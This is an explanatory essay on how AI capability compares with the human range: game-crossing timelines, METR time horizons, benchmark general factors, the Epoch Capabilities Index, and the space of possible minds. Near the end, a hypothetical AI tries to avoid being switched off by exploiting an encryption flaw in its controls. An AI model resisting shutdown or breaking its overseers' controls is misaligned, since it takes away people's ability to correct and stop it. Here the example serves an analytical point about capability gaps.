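The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), which uses Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. Beginners are rated about 800, and the roboticist Hans Moravec put a program at about that level in 1957, though apparently without giving a source. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and the highest-rated human, Kasparov, was at 2851. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not make a machine the stronger player overall. Even with 1997 as the end date, programs took 40 years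 to go from beginner level to the top of the human range.

The records for the other games are weaker. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when IBM's Arthur Samuel showed a program on television that could reportedly beat novices, and the end to 1994, when the program Chinook took the world title from Marion Tinsley. They had drawn all six games before Tinsley withdrew because he had cancer, so Chinook was close to his level rather than clearly above it.

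*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) is based on only informed guesses for the early programs, which suggest that they were better than beginners by 1987. It dates the end of the crossing to the year DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. A later version won 89 out of 100 games against the version that beat Ke Jie.

StarCraft is a fast video game in which players command armies. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) relied on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs to date when AI reached beginner level. In 2018 the program AlphaStar won 5–0 against a strong professional who came about 13th on that year's circuit. Korzekwa does not treat this as proof that AlphaStar was better than the best humans, and how it compares with human players depends on whether the rules let a machine give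 commands faster than a person can.

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that a program has to sort into categories, with five guesses for each picture. Five people tried the task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median score was 81%, an error rate of 19%. A program first beat that in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%. The upper level of human performance was the 5.1% error rate of one person who had learned many of the categories and practised on a few hundred images. A program beat that in 2015, with an error rate of 4.5%, so programs took only about three years to go from passing the median to passing the upper level.

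The three years for ImageNet cover much less of the human range than the 49 years for chess. The ImageNet period starts with the median volunteer instead of a raw beginner and ends with somebody who had practised a little, while chess champions train from childhood. If millions of people had competed at sorting photographs since they were six, the best of them might have stayed ahead of the machines for longer.

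AI Impacts concludes that AI takes decades to cross the human range in narrow skills, which is evidence against a very narrow range. But it warns that most of its examples are board games, and that it had not looked properly at tasks like arithmetic, where even early computers were far faster than any person. A reader commenting on *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post about this evidence by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance of winning, so there would be no decades-long record of matches for a task where machines crossed the human range in an afternoon.

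The method also affects how quickly programs cross the human range. As another reader of the post explains, early chess programs looked at every sequence of moves up to a certain length. If each additional move multiplies the number of sequences by 30, and computers double in speed every two years, it takes about ten years to look one move further ahead. Strong human players ignore most of the possibilities because they can see that they are bad. AlphaGo learned to do something similar, and in about six months Go programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating one of the world's best players. The slow crossings may therefore reflect exhaustive search as much as the distance between a beginner and a champion.

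### Harmful mutations

AI Impacts thinks that small changes to an AI wouldn't necessarily take it from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, even though only small genetic differences separate the two people. Its reason is the way differences between people arise.

Every generation brings new mutations, and a mutation that affects the brain is more likely to harm it than to improve it. Natural selection removes the harmful ones, but slowly, so everybody carries some. A simple model from population genetics gives the number. If each child has U new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces the expected number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, then the average person carries

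N = U / s.

If each child has one new mutation and each mutation reduces reproductive success by 1%, people would carry an average of 100 such mutations. Individuals would typically differ from that average by about ten. If these mutations affect thinking, people will vary in intelligence for as long as new mutations appear.

This calculation doesn't measure how hard it would be to design a better brain. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't mean that the machine was easy to invent or that adding a random part would improve it. AI Impacts gives the extreme example of a brain-dead person, whose brain has much the same architecture as a living person's. Nobody would conclude that an AI at the level of a dead human needs only a small adjustment to reach the level of a living one.

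The argument weakens Yudkowsky's inference from similar brains to rapid AI progress, and equally weakens the opposite inference, that AI must progress slowly because people differ so much. If Einstein was mostly a human being with unusually few faults, the gap between him and the village idiot shows what removing faults can achieve, but a machine that went far beyond Einstein would need something else.

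### Alexander's explanations

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing and had used Go to support it. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an enormous head start, and less than twenty years later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. After seeing the AI Impacts data, he came to believe that machines more often cross the human range gradually. He then tried to explain why they would spend so long in that range if it is only a tiny part of the scale.

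He does not find harmful mutations a satisfying explanation for this. They account for differences between people, but the difference between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably greater than that between an average person and Einstein.

Alexander next considers whether human brains are badly suited to these tasks. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it can only run the building game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages only a couple of operations per second even though the computer is extremely fast. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, using a brain that evolved for other things. The worst players would then play about as badly as possible, while the best would have found a way to use more of the brain's power. But driving relies on seeing and moving, which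 brains evolved to do, and in 2017 he thought self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

Another explanation is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others. A self-driving car has superhuman reflexes and never gets lost, but ice on the road or an animal running out may confuse it. Its average performance falls within the human range, though hardly any of its individual abilities do. Alexander accepted that this happens but was surprised that the average falls within the human range so often. The reader's point about contests partly explains this, since people don't bother to compare themselves with machines on tasks where the average falls outside that range. Of Alexander's explanations, this one best fits the language models of 2026, because they solve famous mathematical problems but still fall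 short on some tasks that require judgment.

It seemed to him that Hofstadter was right, and that this explained all the data. Humans may be so far beyond other animals that there is enormous room between Einstein and a chimpanzee, and harmful mutations may spread people out across it. He compares this to blue whales. Two subspecies of blue whale differ in size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do, because evolution had found a way to make very large animals and could easily make them larger.

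Alexander offers brain size as weak support. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500. He says the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. By these figures, the first gap is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against at least 550. Brain size is also a poor measure of intelligence in people.

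Even if Alexander is right that the range is wide, that is not entirely reassuring. Evolution produced humans from ape-like ancestors in a few million years, a short time for evolution, so intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works. He compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but could then be made bigger by adding more hydrogen.

### An imaginary scale

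Alexander makes up a "Zoological IQ" to show what a wide human range would look like. A mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein is 150 points, five times the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot.

Suppose developers take five years to build an AI that scores 20, and it keeps gaining four points a year. It would take another 7.5 years to match the village idiot and 37.5 more to match Einstein. People would have more than a generation to get used to machines of roughly human ability.

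Now suppose that the AI's score doubles every year instead. The time it takes to get from a score of A to a score of B is

T = log₂(B / A) years,

where log₂ counts the number of doublings. The AI goes from 20 to 50 in about 1.3 years, and from 50 to 200 in exactly two. It would match the average person after the first of those two years and Einstein after the second.

Everybody's position on the scale is the same in both cases, but the crossing takes almost nineteen times as long in the first as in the second. Proving that Einstein belongs far to the right would therefore not show that AI will take a long time to reach him. A forecaster also has to know how AI's score will grow, which is impossible for a scale with made-up numbers. Real tests have a milder form of the same problem. The forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, whose title refers to the vertical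 axis of a chart, argues that test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. It is also unclear whether any single scale can compare minds as different as those of humans and AI.

### Time horizons and freelance work

METR avoids some of these difficulties by measuring tasks in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon. METR's researchers time people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long those people take, at which the model has a 50% success rate.

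The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, and the current rate is faster, at about one doubling every 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimization tasks.

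The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could affect the trend.

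Having a longer time horizon is different from being further along Yudkowsky's line. A project that takes a good programmer 27 hours may require no more brilliance than one that takes an hour. It may just be longer, with more opportunities to go wrong. An average programmer could finish many such projects with patience, but most physicists could not have discovered general relativity however long they worked at it.

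Ordinary work also has fewer clear answers than METR's tests do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He looks at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. The task lengths estimated by extending METR's trend were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as those Google saw. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

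The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. It measures how often evaluators judge an AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best system at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

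A model that scores 41.3% could be excellent at some types of project and useless at others, so the score doesn't mean that it is 41.3% of the way from beginner to professional. The index also doesn't measure the top of the human range, because it compares AI with the freelancers who did the work, few of whom are likely to be the best in the world.

None of this progress has been as fast as Yudkowsky's argument allows. In Alexander's illustration of it, an AI might reach the level of an average person on the first of January and Einstein's on the second. But while chess took 49 years, these improvements took between one and two, and AI has gone from a few minor results in mathematics to famous open problems in a similar time. Anyone who expected decades of warning based on the history of board games would have been badly wrong.

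It is less clear that Yudkowsky was right about the reason. AI can cross the range of human ability quickly because the range is narrow or because developers are making fast progress. Developers have been moving very fast, with far more money and computing power than the early chess programmers had, and AI now helps with the research. A quick crossing can therefore still take enormous effort. Progress has also been uneven, and a single model may have passed the best humans in some abilities while remaining below the average professional in others. His practical warning, that there may be little time between mediocre and outstanding AI, has held up better than his diagram.

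### Human differences as a unit of measurement

Several forecasters use the differences between humans as a unit for describing AI that surpasses the best humans. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, and that a company can run in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is also better than the best human at the work itself, by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher at an AI company.

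They measure these gaps in doublings. Suppose the top researcher's work is worth eight times as much as the median researcher's, which is three doublings. The superintelligent researcher has to be twice that far above the top one, or six doublings, so its work is worth 64 times as much as the top researcher's. If they had measured the gaps by subtraction, the top researcher would be 7 units above the median and the superintelligent one another 14 units above that. Its work would then be worth 22 units, less than three times the top researcher's 8. So "twice the gap" can describe a very good colleague or something close to a whole research institute, depending on whether the gap is measured by subtraction or in doublings.

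The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same group, drops the requirement for 30 times the speed and 30 times the copies. A superhuman AI researcher now has to match the top human's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, within a limited computing budget. Superintelligence still has to be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional on almost any intellectual task. Because some professions are more selective than others, the median professional here means the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, had trained for the job.

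For researchers, the group now measures the gaps in standard deviations. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 740, a superintelligent researcher is nine above it. On a normal, bell-shaped curve, only about one person in nine billion billion is that far above the median, or roughly one person in every billion Earths. The group itself asks readers to imagine drawing researchers from parallel Earths.

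Nobody has met such a person, so the unit is useful only if a standard deviation means the same thing beyond the range people have observed. Suppose each one doubles the value of a researcher's work. Three then multiply it by eight, and nine multiply it by 512. But the doubling might stop after four or five, because there is a limit to what a researcher can learn from a given set of experiments, however good their judgment. Each further standard deviation might also more than double the value, if a much better researcher could find methods that no human would think of.

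Harmful mutations give another reason for caution. In the simple model above, the average person has 100 of them and the standard deviation is ten, so a person with none would be only ten standard deviations above average. The real limit may be much higher, since Alexander cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in theory produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. Both figures are based on human genes, and an AI's abilities depend on different things.

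The width of the human range also affects how soon the group expects superintelligence. The group estimated how quickly AI's research taste would improve based on how quickly AI had crossed the human range on various measures. In the median case, if better taste were the only source of progress, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings came faster and faster.

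In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), after METR's report on Anthropic. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts are about AI reaching the top of the human range, where people can still compare its work with that of real experts. No human researcher could serve as a comparison for an AI beyond that range, such as one nine standard deviations above the median.

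## Whether minds can be placed on one scale

People who call an AI smarter than Einstein, or nine standard deviations better than the median researcher, treat intelligence as a single scale on which every mind has a place. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about where Einstein belongs on that scale, and some philosophers doubt that the scale exists. If those philosophers are right, "smarter than Einstein" must mean something else, and a chart of rising intelligence does not plot a definite quantity.

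### The linear model

The writer Kevin Kelly made this objection in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but it makes little sense to rank either on a single scale of intelligence.

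Chilson and Schwitzgebel made a more careful version of the argument in February 2026, building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider. They reject what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. On this model, AI begins with programs that do one thing, such as playing chess, then reaches human level and then superintelligence. People who predict an intelligence explosion often rely on the linear model, because intelligence can grow exponentially only if it is a quantity.

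Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and a mind can do well in some and badly in others. To calculate an overall score, someone has to decide how much each one counts, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every such decision is arbitrary. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while another, just as plausible, gives a very different result.

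Suppose a doctor scores 60 at designing drugs and 70 at reading scans, while an AI scores 95 and 30. If the two skills count equally, the doctor is ahead, with an average of 65 to the AI's 62.5. If drug design counts twice as much, which is also a legitimate weighting, the AI is ahead by 73 to 63.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. An AI that scored 97 and 75 would be ahead of the doctor however anyone weighted the two skills. The weights would hardly matter for a superintelligence either, since it would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. So people can use the word "superintelligence" without believing in a single scale, and "smarter than Einstein" can mean better than Einstein at almost every cognitive task.

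Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain worse than humans at some things for as long as its design differs from a brain's. This prediction about engineering is less secure than their point about weights. Developers can look for a system's weaknesses and train them away, and AI could be built very differently from a brain without being worse at anything people care about.

Their argument is stronger against the idea of "human-level" AI. People have long changed the standard, for example by deciding that chess didn't require much intelligence once machines were good at it. The standard also reflects what one species finds easy. Humans learn languages effortlessly but can hold very little in mind, and they can't navigate by echolocation as dolphins do. Schneider warns that people who plan to start worrying when AI is about as good as a normal person at everything may be caught off guard.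 An AI could become superhuman at most things while still failing at something every adult can do.

### Familiar and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how familiar an intelligence is instead of how high it ranks. Intelligences range from familiar to strange, depending on how much they think like us. An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, by doing what we would do, or inwardly, by using the same mental processes. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, though even octopuses, like us, have to find food and mates. They consider AI the strangest intelligence people have met so far.

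Their main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees a difference, yet a program that recognized the original gives the altered version an absurd label. Critics took these errors as proof that such programs had never learned what the objects were, but a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

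The comparison is fair as a point about what the errors prove. It is less reassuring to someone who has to use the system, because people know much more about which pictures fool humans than about which will fool a particular program.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

The main attempt at a scale for every possible mind comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in 2007. They imagine an agent, which could be a person or a program, that acts in an environment and receives rewards. Its universal intelligence is

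Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale with a maximum of 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, which serves as a measure of complexity. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

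This measure gives every agent a single score without favouring the tasks that humans like. But the score depends on how the formula weights environments, which depends on the programming language used to describe them. In a language with a built-in command for the rules of chess, a chess environment takes only a few bits to describe, so a chess program scores much higher than it would in a language that needs hundreds of bits for the rules. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that, for any agent a computer could run, some language gives it a score close to the maximum.

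There is also no general method for calculating K, so nobody can use the formula as a test. The formula gives simple environments more weight, which is reasonable, but other weightings would be reasonable too, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

### Test scores that rise together

If systems that were good at one kind of task were always good at the others, every sensible weighting would produce about the same ranking. People partly fit this pattern. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this with a general factor, a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation among people.

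AI models' scores on different tests rise together even more strongly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks, or standard tests, rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

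Researchers often summarize such scores with principal components. Suppose many models have taken ten tests. An analyst gives each test a weight, adds up each model's weighted scores, and looks for the weights that spread the totals out as much as possible. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or the analyst could increase the spread just by making every weight bigger. This weighted sum is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

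If there are k tests, all scaled to have the same spread, and every pair has a correlation of r, the first component's share of the total variation is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

The first component accounts for only 10% of the variance in ten unrelated tests, but about 76% in ten tests with correlations of 0.73. A large first component therefore just reflects high correlations and doesn't explain what causes them.

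In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores across a large collection of benchmarks. Krakauer cites a 2024 study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which the general factor accounted for about 66%. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. The researchers used different tests and somewhat different methods, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but all are large.

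Epoch AI's second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

### Possible causes of the general factor

One reason for the high correlations is that newer models are better at nearly everything. A model from 2025 will outscore a model from 2019 on almost any test, just as a sixteen-year-old would outscore a six-year-old. Krakauer tried to remove this effect by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date. In a set of 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains part of the general factor but far from all of it.

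Krakauer also thinks the factor may be weakening. When he looked at separate periods, its share on four benchmarks peaked at 92% in 2023 and early 2024, then fell to 64% after companies began releasing models trained to reason at length. The drop would fit the idea that developers are now specializing, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, which he acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor.

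Model size is another possible cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 19 sets of reasoning problems and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of their shared variation. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, and Kearns concluded that it was mostly a stand-in for size. But when Kearns assumed that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, the dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and about 37%. This happened whether or not the calculation took size into account, and the new factors were also correlated with size. The choice of curve seems to have made more difference than size did, so even the number of dimensions in the data can depend on an analyst's assumptions.

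Epoch AI describes two explanations that would produce similar test scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. In a deep world, an AI that becomes brilliant at mathematics should soon be brilliant at running a clinical trial, whereas in a contingent world somebody has to train it for that.

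### Correlations within one group

Even if one deep ability explained all the models' scores, that would not put humans on the same scale, because a correlation describes only the group in which researchers measured it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that a general factor works for people because human brains are fairly similar to one another, and that one works for language models because they are also fairly similar to one another. The two factors are only loosely related. He imagines a bat studying humans and reporting that they have astonishing vision but atrocious sonar.

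Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests to compare people and models directly. In one, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people scored 0.96 out of 1 on an easy version with pictures and 0.88 on a hard one. They scored about 0.98 overall when the researchers showed them a record of their earlier moves, so they mostly had difficulty remembering. The models always had this record, but several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5 went from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of what the picture already showed, so it had trouble using the information in picture form.

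Across all the tests, eight of the ten models either showed no tendency to struggle where people struggled or did relatively better there. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the human pattern about as well as people match one another. Newer models may be more human-like in this respect, though a sample of eleven people and ten models is too small to conclude much about the trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

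The best-known attempt to put all AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It deals with a practical problem, which is that models from different years have rarely taken the same tests. Old benchmarks are too easy for new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, link the tests together by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. Their formula is

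score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α controls how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the model scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimated C at 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty (D) of 2 and a slope (α) of 4. For GPT-5, α(C − D) is 4 × 0.65 = 2.6, and σ(2.6) gives an expected score of 93%. For GPT-4, it is 4 × (−0.4) = −1.6, which gives 17%. If the slope were 1, GPT-5 would score 66% and GPT-4 would score 40%. In practice, the scores are known, and a computer finds the values of C, D and α that fit them best.

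The first version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. Some errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and concede that it can't fully describe what a model can do.

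To make the numbers easier to read, Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index measures breadth as well as skill, so a highly specialized system can score low despite excelling in its own field.

### Four axes and nine groups of people

People are hard to place on this index. On a test of simple visual physics, three volunteers got almost everything right. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four possible answers each, skilled people from other fields got 22%, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do well on the science questions and badly on the physics test, and no single number can reproduce both results.

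In September 2026, researchers published an extended index with four axes instead of one. They treated nine groups of people, from average people and high-school students to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights that set how much each ability counts towards the score. The index adds up the weighted abilities, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers computed the axes from the scores, then named each one after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

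| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics | Above all nine groups |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, including freelance projects | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Below people, but no current model has taken the main tests |

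The four-axis version was much better than a one-axis version at predicting scores the researchers had held back. This supports the view that one number loses a good deal of information, especially when the comparison includes people.

The individual results deserve more caution. On the scientific axis, every model since 2023 scores above every human group, although nobody thinks the 2023 models were better scientists than a committee of experts. The tests reward knowledge of facts from across a whole field, which no human expert has.

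The data are also sparse. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and a typical test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, many arrangements of abilities fit equally well, and repeated runs of the calculation at first produced two different sets of axes. To get one set, the researchers had to assume that newer models in a family usually improve on older ones, and that more expert groups of people are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis.

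Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently from the other six. In those four, the best models were still below average people on fluid intelligence but about to overtake every human group on long tasks. In the other six, the best models had probably passed average people on fluid intelligence but would not pass committees of experts on long tasks until mid-2027.

The second assumption also presupposes that part of the linear model holds for humans. Nobody tested whether domain experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and the people in each group change from test to test. On one benchmark the "domain expert" is a biologist with a doctorate, and on another it is a student with three gold medals from the International Mathematical Olympiad. No one person has all of those skills, so a model that scores below this composite expert could still outperform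 every individual in it on most of the tests.

### Order and distance

A single ranking works fairly well if we compare only AI models, not people. Lewis argues that even then capability has "no good y-axis", meaning that we can't measure how far apart the models are. A thermometer shows which of two days was hotter, and also whether the temperature rose more from Monday to Tuesday than from Tuesday to Wednesday. Test scores can rank models in a roughly similar way, but comparing the gaps between them requires a unit that means the same amount everywhere on the scale. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has such a unit.

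The size of the gap between two models depends on the curve used to turn scores into capability. Suppose four models score 50%, 73%, 95% and 98% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On Epoch's S-shaped curve, the gap between the first two is about one unit, and so is the gap between the last two. If capability instead rises in a straight line with the score, the first gap is 23 points and the last is three, almost eight times smaller. The order of the four models is the same either way. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data about as well as the S-shaped curve did.

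Lewis doesn't think this choice changes the broad shape of Epoch's chart much. He is more worried that the formula uses the same curve for every benchmark even though the benchmarks keep changing. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. At about that time, researchers began releasing many new tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning, skills that companies were training their new models in. By Lewis's estimate, the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Some of the acceleration could therefore come from the tests, though he calls his evidence for this far from conclusive.

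Even a perfect scale for test results would not directly measure how good a person or an AI is at the subject. Chess has an excellent scale for the odds of winning, and the best programs now never lose to people. By those odds, the programs are infinitely better than any grandmaster, which isn't what anyone means by being better at chess. Time horizons create a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

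Epoch AI takes a more optimistic view of its index. It says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though other things people care about may not rise in proportion. Lewis grants that people can sometimes compare gaps without a proper unit. Most would agree, for instance, that the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States. Such judgments can support a claim that one new model was a big step and another a small one, but not that AI is improving exponentially, because the same ranking of models fits a straight line, an exponential or a curve that flattens out.

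Lewis recommends asking about particular effects instead, such as how many computer systems attackers have broken into, or how much customers will pay for a better model. For the nerve disease, we would count the patients an AI's treatment cures, and that count has a natural unit and a true zero. That number doesn't measure whether the AI is twice as intelligent as a human doctor, but a hospital doesn't need to know that.

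### A genius or an optimizer with gaps

People who imagine AI as a genius draw on what they know about gifted humans. If a new colleague has designed a gene therapy, nobody checks whether she can read the labels on a graph. A virtual biologist might design the therapy and then misread the graph, and the mistake could go unnoticed because no human biologist would make it. Part of the appeal of Amodei's picture was that scientists would know how to look for the AI's errors, but an AI with weaknesses no human shares doesn't fit that picture.

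The optimizer picture allows for strange abilities, but people who use it often imagine that the machine will find the best plan for its goal. A system with gaps in its abilities may miss that plan, because it will get some of the probabilities in its expected-utility calculation badly wrong. An AI trying to avoid being switched off, for example, might discover a flaw in the encryption that protects its controls but overlook the security camera above the power switch. Its overseers could benefit from such a mistake, but they can't plan on it unless they know where the gaps are.

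An optimizer doesn't have to be flawless to be dangerous. It needs only the abilities its plan requires, just as a burglar who can pick locks doesn't need to be good at chess.

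## The space of possible minds and the case for alien motives

An AI's motives determine how it uses its abilities. People who expect those motives to be alien usually start from the space of possible minds, the set of all ways a thinking system could be built. Human minds occupy one small region of that space. Proponents of this view argue that a mind that people build in a different way will probably fall outside that region and want things that no human wants, though most of the dispute is over how likely this is.

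### A map of minds

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* in 1984. According to Yampolskiy's summary in *The Universe of Minds* (2014), Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do and then explain those abilities by how the systems work, rather than divide the world into things with minds and things without. He also expected the space to have many gaps, with no smooth transition between some kinds of mind. In *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan includes in this space animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that anyone might build.

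Sloman had proposed the idea as a research programme, and Yudkowsky turned it into a warning. In his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, he draws all humans as a tiny dot in a sphere of possible minds. Around the dot is an ellipse of transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than humans but would still be people in some sense. Around that is a larger region of posthuman minds that transhumans could grow into. The rest of the sphere contains minds too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits inside a larger space of optimization processes, where Yudkowsky also puts natural selection, since it produces complicated designs without having a mind.

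The dot is small because of how sexual reproduction works. Suppose an organ needs ten genes, and each gene occurs independently in half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have the complete organ. As Yudkowsky (2006) explains in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, evolution can therefore build complicated machinery only out of genes that nearly everyone already has. People have the same brain parts and differ in small adjustments. AI designs face no similar constraint, and he writes that two of them might have less in common than a person and a petunia, which share some molecular machinery that is two billion years old.

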